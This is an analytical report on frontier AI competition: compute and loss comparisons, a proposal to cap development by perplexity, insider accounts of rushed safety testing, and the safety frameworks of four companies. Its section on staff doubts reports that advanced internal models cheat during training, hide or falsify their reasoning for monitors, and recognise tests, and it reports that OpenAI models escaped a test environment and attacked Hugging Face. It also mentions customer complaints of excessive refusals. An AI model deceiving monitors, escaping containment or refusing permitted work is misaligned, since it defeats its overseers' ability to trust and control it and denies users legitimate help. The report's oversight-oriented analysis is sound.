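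Post-training is the most important omission from a calculation based on pre-training tokens, and it shapes much of what the finished model can do and what it refuses to do. To turn MAI-Base-1 into MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. Each specialist's training ran for up to thousands of steps, and the model had to write out its attempts before it could learn from them.

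A count of operations also does not reflect how well a company uses them. Microsoft says that matching MAI-Base-2's results with MAI-Base-1's training method would have taken 6.3 to 12.7 times as much compute. On those figures, the older method would have needed between 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models as training methods improve.

### Why the sum fails for Olympus

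Reuters reported that Olympus had 2 trillion parameters. The formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and the report gave neither.

If Olympus was a mixture of experts with 3% of its parameters active, about the same share as MAI-Base-2, and Amazon trained it on 5 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If every parameter was active and Amazon used 30 trillion tokens, it would have taken 3.6 × 10^26, or 200 times as many. Both versions fit the headline figure of 2 trillion parameters. We can't check the compute using the number of chips and days of training either, because the report did not include those numbers.

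### What Amazon, Google and Meta disclose

Amazon has been much more open about Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Anyone can check these figures in the published weights, but the weights do not show what text Amazon trained the model on or how much, so they are not enough to estimate the training compute.

In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) concentrated on benchmark results, speed and cost. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Ergo scored 74.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. Ergo trailed both models on software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of the training data, scoring 65.4% against 85.3% for Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the longest of these private tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1%.

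Amazon considers the private software tasks the most objective measure of Ergo. Amazon chose the tasks, so any bias would probably favour Ergo, which makes the model's gap behind the leading companies believable. Judged by its DeepSWE score alone, Amazon would seem to have caught up with them. Ergo did beat every other open-weights model on the private tasks. It finished them in 14.3 minutes on average at a cost of $1.41, faster and slightly cheaper than its closest open rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

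Google publishes far less about how it builds its models. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Carbon as the company's strongest model, especially for cybersecurity and long tasks. Google does not appear to have published parameter or token counts for any Gemini 4 model. It disclosed that earlier versions of Gemini were mixtures of experts trained on its own chips, but described the training data only in broad categories.

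Meta has become less open about size since Behemoth. It kept Muse Spark's size secret and appears to have done the same with Muse Wonder, its larger model of October 2026. Microsoft has become more open since MAI-1-preview, possibly because it still has to convince customers that it can build a frontier model without OpenAI, and publishing technical details helps.

A company's openness about a model's size does not necessarily match its openness about safety tests. Apollo Research's finding that Muse Spark recognises tests is public, for example, but the model's size is not. That finding is more useful than a parameter count for judging a safety review. Microsoft describes internal and independent red teaming of MAI-Thinking-1, but the figures it has given for MAI-Base-2 concern pre-training and cannot show how a product built on that model will behave.

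### Measuring a base model by log-perplexity

In November 2026, Microsoft also published MAI-Base-2's log-perplexity, or loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Researchers calculate a model's log-perplexity using text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then average the results over the whole text. If a model gave one correct token a 50% chance and another a 25% chance, the two results would be 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity would be 1.04. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a 100% chance would score zero.

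*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Suleyman gave scores of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and 0.878 for MAI-Base-1 on OpenAI's test set, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. He said this put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He had gone further in October, telling staff that Microsoft's model was better, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026).

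The fall from 0.878 to 0.819 means that the typical probability the model gave to the right token rose only from about 42% to 44%. Even small gains are hard to achieve. Writers make choices that nobody could foresee, so no model can predict text perfectly, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Microsoft's figures imply that the older method would have needed roughly 20 to 45 times MAI-Base-1's compute to match MAI-Base-2.

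Scores from different companies usually can't be compared, because the companies use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 25 tokens and another cuts it into 20 longer ones. A model with an average loss of 0.8 on the 25 tokens has a total loss of 20, and so does a model with an average loss of 1.0 on the 20 tokens. Both predict the passage equally well, even though the first model's average loss is a fifth lower.

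Microsoft and OpenAI avoid both problems here because they used the same test set and tokenizer. For other companies, Suleyman suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Microsoft had already used this method to compare MAI-Base-1 with open-weights models, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did better than MAI-Base-1 on all four tests.

OpenAI's older scores are less certain. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such an error wouldn't affect the comparison between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

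Even a fair comparison of base models reveals little about the finished products. In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but o1, which learned to reason through problems step by step, scores 142.5 on an index of general capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either, about 0.876, and scores 137. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, how much it costs to run, or whether it can work reliably for hours. A product based on MAI-Base-2 could be much better or worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

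### The proposal to limit development by loss

Microsoft's score was a response to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who argued on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it as a basis for shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

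OpenAI supported the idea with scores from its own models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

One advantage of the proposed limit on loss is that engineers can measure loss during pre-training, long before a model can follow instructions well enough for most safety tests. The limit would also apply to models that a company never intends to sell, which a review tied to public launches could miss. Unlike a limit on compute, it doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. For this reason, an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, considered loss a much better basis for a limit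 than compute alone.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

He mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A limit on loss would have treated all three as equally advanced.

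Kaplan also warns that companies could change their scores through how they set up training or format the test, without changing what the model can do. His remaining objection is that if companies could not improve their base models any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The limit might then slow progress and still increase the risk.

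How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress depends on how far models can improve with a fixed base. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from open-weights reasoning models. At the same base-model perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weights models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit gave companies a reason to focus on post-training.

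This estimate supports Kaplan's main objection, but the proposal would still have some use. Halving the speed of progress would give safety researchers considerably more time. However, a company that stayed below the limit could still produce a much more capable model, so it would need to keep testing its finished models. Kaplan suggests tracking several things instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but also harder for rival companies to agree on.

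The exchange also produced official data on unreleased models, which is rare. OpenAI's chart included an internal model from November. Anthropic's included three, from August, September and November, and the November model was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, 机器之心 reports. This is stronger evidence than a leak would be that both companies had better models than they were selling. The data do not show why the companies had not released them, but an internal model only weeks old may have been unfinished.

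## What executives and employees say about competitive pressure

OpenAI published loss figures in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. The figures confirmed that both companies had better models than they were selling, but did not show why they had not released them. People at both companies may know the reason, and some have spoken publicly or to reporters. Their credibility depends on what they had access to, what they stood to gain, and whether the company or a document confirms their account.

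### Executives on catching up

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told a staff meeting on 15 October 2026 that Microsoft's new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained with a quarter of the compute. Microsoft had announced MAI-Base-2 that day. According to 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, Microsoft had compared the models privately, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's. Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

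Few people outside OpenAI could know more about its models than Suleyman, but he was praising his audience's own work, and a strong in-house model helps Microsoft bargain with OpenAI. In November, when he published a test score, he claimed only that the two models were close. The compute claim is harder to check because OpenAI has not confirmed any number. Microsoft's published figures imply about 2.4 × 10^25 operations for MAI-Base-2, which would put OpenAI's model near 10^26 if the claim is right. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, noted that Microsoft had given no public benchmarks or release date. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% that day, and Ehsan thought the market was waiting for proof.

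Microsoft was still post-training the model when Suleyman spoke, so much of the safety testing probably lay ahead. His remarks show how keenly Microsoft competes with its partner, but not whether that competition affects its safety reviews.

Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's AI models and chips, was more modest, telling CNBC in June 2026 that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. He hoped they would be among the leading ones within a year, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). His admission is easier to believe than a boast because executives rarely invent weaknesses in their own products, although low expectations can also make the next model look better. Six months later, Ergo still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Amazon's private tasks, which fits his account.

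Ali Farhadi described Microsoft's mission as "self-sufficiency". Suleyman similarly told an interviewer that Microsoft must be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He has also admitted that Microsoft was several months behind Anthropic when Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions", meaning pressure to outpace rival companies or countries, can drive reckless decisions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) cites this warning, which is about the industry in general and is not an admission that Google cut a review short. Sergey Brin's memo about closing Google's gap in AI agents is more direct evidence of pressure inside the company, because Brin was applying that pressure himself. Meta's leaders also seem to have known they were behind,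 since they lowered expectations for Avocado in January 2026 and reportedly discussed licensing Gemini.

### Suppliers, customers and investors

Microsoft's executives talk most about their dependence on suppliers. Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how much compute Microsoft could use to train its own model. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. He has since focused on Anthropic, whose models Microsoft uses heavily and buys without the discount it gets from OpenAI. TNW's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* reported that he wants to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost".

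This gives Microsoft a strong reason to build its own models but less reason to rush them. If a review delays an in-house model by a month, Microsoft pays its suppliers for another month, but its customers still have a working product. A writer at Semafor suggested that staying just behind the leaders could be a good strategy for Microsoft, whose access to OpenAI's models helps its researchers stay close.

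Losing cloud customers would be more serious, because a company that moves its software to another cloud may not come back. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, played down the danger in October 2026. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told investors six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, and that most customers would use several. If he is right, Amazon doesn't need to launch first, since it also earns money from other firms' models. Jassy has an interest in this forecast, because Amazon runs a marketplace for many models and its own have lagged. If customers can switch models easily, a company that releases its model late may also lose them faster.

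Investors' expectations are harder to separate from the other two pressures. Microsoft's shares were down 16% for the year when it launched MAI-Thinking-1, and Semafor reported that investors worried about competitors and about how few people used its assistant, Copilot. Herrera described Amazon's December announcements, including Ergo, as an attempt to answer investors' questions about its AI strategy. Both companies had reason to show progress, but neither account mentions a safety review that hindered them.

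As they prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they would grow and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how each responded in early September. OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Customers can therefore push a company to loosen a safeguard without affecting any launch date.

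Commercial interests also make it hard to judge what executives say about other companies' safety. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (Nellis, 2026) cites one person who told Reuters that in June 2026 Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. Amazon competes with Anthropic and could gain from restrictions on Anthropic's models, but it also owns part of the company and sells those models, so restrictions could cost it money. Knowing Jassy's motives wouldn't show whether the concerns were justified.

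### Shortened testing at OpenAI

Employees have given more specific accounts of safety review than executives. The best-documented account is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed one set of tests into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. The article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

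The tests were part of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. A member of the team responsible confirmed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but he disagreed that they were inadequate. The team had rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn’t cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

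GPT-4o's safety testing lasted longer than one week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside experts tried to make successive versions of the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. Outsiders therefore had access well before launch, but their work continued for weeks after the model's public release.

Both sides agree that managers fixed a date and the reviewers fitted their work around it. They disagree about whether one week was enough, and employees expected the model to pass in any case. The fallback is a reason to take OpenAI's defence seriously, because a bad result could have changed which version came out, even if it could not move the date.

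In April 2025, eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times that they now had days for evaluations that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that some of the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

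When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. That is a weak answer, because the framework describes what OpenAI intends to do and the testers were describing what it did. But faster tools and experience from earlier models can make a short test as good as a long one used to be, so the cut from months to days that the sources reported doesn't mean reviewers did correspondingly less.

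Even employees may not see the whole safety process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. An engineer might therefore believe that nobody had run a test when another team had, or assume that a colleague had dealt with a problem that everyone had missed.

Insiders and a company can disagree even about whether a team still exists. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes its reply that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to one head. Staff could have seen a reorganisation as the end of their team, while the company saw the same work as continuing.

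### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

By November 2026, concern had shifted from how long tests lasted to whether any test would be enough. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

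The sources gave technical reasons. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a higher reward, and it gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning to look for signs of deception, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If this is right, running the same tests for more weeks would be of limited use, because the model may behave well only while it is being watched.

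Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are many more than Reuters had for Olympus, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the debate. The number of sources is weaker evidence of how many employees share these doubts, because worried people have more reason to contact a reporter. The sources may also have mixed interests. Employees who own shares would lose money if releases stopped, which makes their warnings more credible, but calling a model too powerful to sell also makes the company that built it look good.

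The employees were afraid of what executives might do, but none of the accounts in the article describes executives overruling a review to release a particular model. If the sources were right that the strongest models were still unreleased partly because the companies could not make them safe, safety concerns were already affecting releases.

A model that stays inside a company can still cause harm. "Keeping a model internal doesn’t make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell but that its staff used "heavily" for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped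 a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which no decision about a public launch could have prevented.

These accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic and may not apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are larger, have other businesses and mostly have less capable models. Employees there have complained about other things. Some at Microsoft were annoyed when it cut off their access to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but Semafor's sources described a dispute about cost and using Microsoft's own tools. The current and former Google DeepMind employees who spoke to Axios blamed delays on low morale, and the former Amazon scientist who mocked Olympus was criticising its quality. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Washington Post that outsiders have no meaningful assurance that companies follow their own safety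 policies, but he was speaking about the industry and did not describe a review he had seen at Google. None of these accounts shows whether managers at the four companies have shortened a safety review.

### From pressure to a weaker review

Executives and employees who say they feel competitive pressure are describing a motive for weakening safety review. Competition weakened a review only if managers cut its time, staff or scope because of rivals, and reviewers therefore learned less or accepted more risk.

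An OpenAI employee confirmed that the tests of GPT-4o had less time than the team wanted. The Post's sources blamed a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders, who could have had reasons other than competition for choosing it. The Financial Times' sources said rivals were the reason for the shorter tests in 2025. Neither report identifies a danger that reviewers missed because they ran out of time.

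Company policies are firmer evidence that rivals matter, because lawyers and executives approve the wording. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models and tied it partly to whether the company still believed it had a significant lead. Both companies' release conditions take rivals into account, but this doesn't prove that either company has used these provisions.

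A company can slow down despite competitive pressure. In August 2026, while competing closely with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares, OpenAI slowed Astra and announced a two-week pause in training. It slowed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over such concerns. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind its risk thresholds at the same time, so the case is a poor guide to how the company will treat its next model.

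Pressure can also affect a review without shortening it. Managers might choose easier tests, accept a weaker safeguard or move a worried colleague to another project. Launch dates would not reveal such changes, so testimony is especially useful, but it is also hard to confirm because usually only a few people were present.

### The case for competition

Some people argue that competition improves safety because customers want products they can trust. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files will avoid one that deletes them. Amazon publicly supports both safety and bold use of AI. In September 2026, it called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later, its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using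 AI (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026). Amazon sells computing power to those companies, so it would profit if they took his advice. But he has a point about the brake, because a final check can't make up for a model that is unsafe by design.

Consumers sometimes reward restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in early 2026, days after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. This is limited evidence about safety reviews, because Anthropic refused a particular use and did not delay a launch. OpenAI announced its own military deal within hours.

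The argument works best for harms to the customer. Buyers notice when an assistant loses their data, and they can switch to another one. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, and they may dislike it if it also blocks some of their own requests, which users of Fable and Mythos complained about. Competition could therefore make models more reliable but still leave companies with too little reason to test for the worst dangers.

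A second argument for fast release is that developers learn things from use that they can't learn from tests. Anthropic's September updates support this, since they responded to criticisms of models that customers were already using. Suleyman makes a similar argument about product quality, saying that Microsoft needs to see how people use Copilot in order to improve its models. But Microsoft learned some of this by having its own employees switch to Copilot, and it can learn more from a staged release. Developers can learn about rare and severe harms from experience only after someone has suffered them.

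The companies' own calls for shared limits suggest that the market doesn't reward caution enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes AI companies will agree on common limits to development, as quoted by thezvi. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. If careful companies reliably won customers, each could slow down alone and would have less need for a promise from the others.

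Such statements can be self-serving too, because a limit on all companies would also hold back a rival that was about to catch up. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies are to blame for the race because they stalled regulation for years. A New York state legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) complained that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company that sincerely wants to slow down should be willing to support a law that would require it to.

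## What company policies require before a launch

AI companies began publishing policies on dangerous models in September 2023, and sixteen of them promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to have one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards or a halt. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta each have a framework. It is hard to hold executives to their remarks about safety, but a framework is a written commitment that outsiders can at least compare with what the company later did.

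### The four frameworks side by side

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) date from April 2026. Google's is the fourth version since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year. It does not appear to have published a newer version, so the rules were almost two years old when it released its Ergo model in December 2026.

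| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Its own models that fall under EU, Californian or New York frontier rules; other models after heavy fine-tuning | Its own frontier models; later versions if they gain materially in ability | Its own frontier models | Its own models that are likely to set a new high in a catastrophic risk area, or took at least 10^26 operations to train |
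| Dangers tested | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy; loss of control; manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The same weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Thresholds | Low, medium, high and critical | "Tracked" levels for significant harm and "critical" levels for severe harm | One for each danger | Moderate or lower, high and critical |
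| When tests happen | During and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment; then at least every six months | At various points in development; a full assessment before the first external release | During training, before deployment and before major updates | Throughout development, usually again near the end of training |
| Who signs off | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | "The appropriate governance function" | Senior leadership | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
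| At a threshold | At high or critical, safeguards must bring the risk down to medium or low; otherwise a pause | No external release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No deployment until safeguards are adequate | At high, no deployment until the risk is moderate or lower; at critical, limits on development too |
| What is published | Abilities, limits, relevant test results and risk rating | Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | Information about safety tests, at launch | A report on risks, tests and safeguards for each release |
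| Use by staff | No separate approval | Approval for high-risk uses at the research and misalignment levels | No separate approval | Regular risk assessments; need for approval unclear |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

All four companies test whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Meta leaves out nuclear weapons because it thinks the main obstacle is getting the materials, not the knowledge. The companies agree less about dangers that come from the model itself. Amazon has no threshold for loss of control. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to its list in 2026 but has not yet set risk levels for either, so testers could find a worrying ability without giving it a rating.

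The frameworks apply to the company that builds a model, and mostly not to companies that resell it. When Amazon offers Claude to its cloud customers, Anthropic's policy governs the model. Microsoft's framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train it. If the original compute is unknown, Microsoft assumes it was 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold for fine-tuning at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An OpenAI model that Microsoft puts into Copilot with little change falls under Microsoft's general AI rules, which are less specific about catastrophic risks.

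Most of the thresholds depend on judgement. Microsoft rates a model as high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift", or extra ability, to certain attackers, and Amazon asks whether the uplift is "material". Neither company attaches a number to these words, so careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Meta comes closest to giving numbers that outsiders could check. Its first cyber test is a set of simple hacking challenges, and Meta counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in each category. Allowing ten attempts makes the test sensitive, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of attempts would have about a 75% chance of solving a challenge.

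The same arithmetic makes Meta's standard for refusals look less strict. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of questions in a biological weapons test, and 40% when testers use common tricks to get past the safeguards. If each request had an independent 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer, ten requests would produce at least one about 89% of the time. Real requests are not independent, and a single answer might be useless to an attacker. Meta also looks at other evidence and may set a higher standard for more capable models. But the example shows why a high refusal rate on a test doesn't by itself make a dangerous ability safe to release.

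In April 2026, Meta changed its framework so that more models will reach the high and critical thresholds, but the consequences of reaching them are milder. Under the old version, a model generally crossed either threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now it is usually enough that the model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also replaced the instruction "Stop" at the critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high threshold with "Deploy with mitigations".

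Meta dated this version of its rules 7 April, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The company may have followed the new rules internally for months, but outsiders had at most a day to compare them with the old ones before the first launch they applied to.

The companies also differ in how clearly they say who decides. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer must approve a deployment. Alexandr Wang, who held that post when the framework came out, also ran the laboratory that built Muse Spark, so the same person was responsible for producing the model and for approving its release. Amazon's evaluators report a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, as well as to the Chief Security Officer and a lawyer. Microsoft gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, who should have less of a personal stake in the launch. Google's framework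 does not identify its "governance function", so a reader can't tell how independent it is.

### One model through Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft describes its steps in enough detail to follow an imaginary model, Larch, from training to launch. Larch takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, enough to bring it under European rules and therefore under Microsoft's framework.

While Larch is still in pre-training, Microsoft looks for early signs of danger, which it calls leading indicators. It starts with hard general benchmarks in six areas, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. These come before tests about weapons or hacking because a model usually needs these general abilities before it can do anything very dangerous. Microsoft prefers benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every strong model passes can't measure further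 improvement.

Larch's programming scores rise sharply halfway through the run. Microsoft may pause to review it, but does not have to. The company repeats the benchmarks when pre-training ends and again after post-training. By then Larch matches the best models at software engineering, so Microsoft must carry out what it calls a deeper capability assessment.

This first stage saves effort because most of Microsoft's models are small or specialised and never need the deeper tests. But it relies on general ability, and a small model trained mainly to find security holes might score poorly in five of the six areas and still be dangerous. Microsoft plans to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests as those tests improve.

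The deeper assessment is meant to find the most that Larch can do. Testers may fine-tune it for hacking, connect it to other software or have several copies work together. They should put in as much effort as a realistic attacker could. Microsoft's internal experts, who are independent of the development team, decide whether to bring in an outside organisation, which may test Larch or only review Microsoft's tests.

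Suppose the testers find that Larch can help a moderately skilled attacker discover unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into a destructive attack, which fits Microsoft's description of high cyber risk. Suppose they also find that it gives some help to a biologist with a doctorate who wants to make a known weapon, which is only a medium risk. Larch would need further review and safeguards because a single high rating is enough to require them.

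The assessors have considerable freedom at this stage. They can consider what else is already available to an attacker and whether society has other defences. They can also consider the safeguards Microsoft could build around the model, even though the result is called a "pre-mitigation" score. If they decided that these factors reduced Larch's cyber risk from high to medium, Microsoft could deploy it under its ordinary rules, so the rating may matter more than the final vote.

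If Larch gets a high rating, Microsoft has to tighten security around its parameters so that most criminal groups and disloyal employees could not steal them. It encrypts them, limits who can reach them and has testers try to break in. To reduce misuse, Microsoft can monitor customers' accounts, give the model to trusted users first and train it to refuse dangerous requests. It then tests Larch again. If the cyber risk is still high, the engineers must improve the safeguards. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it has promised to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

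Finally, the team sends the results to the executive officers and recommends a launch. It has to argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy Larch securely. The officers or their delegates then decide whether to launch. After the launch, Microsoft runs the general benchmarks at least every six months, because new tools and further fine-tuning can make an old model more capable.

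Microsoft doesn't set a minimum length for any of these steps. Managers could choose Larch's launch date before the deeper assessment begins and give the testers a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The framework would require Microsoft to delay the launch if the testers still found a high risk after safeguards were added. But if they missed the danger because a week was too short, Larch could launch on time without breaking any rule.

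### The board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft used to make some of these decisions jointly with OpenAI. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. In an October 2023 policy statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one needed the board's review before its first release. Staff documented the model's risks, test results and safeguards for the board. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

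On paper, this arrangement was stronger than an internal review because neither company was supposed to launch such a model on its own judgement. But OpenAI and Microsoft both expected to profit from the same launches, so they were not independent of each other as an outside inspector would be. Neither company routinely published the board's decisions, and Microsoft later acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's review.

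The companies' main policies no longer mention the joint board. Microsoft's February 2026 framework gives Microsoft executives the final decision. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety decisions. Neither company appears to have announced that the joint board has closed. It may still review OpenAI models that Microsoft sells, or it may have stopped meeting.

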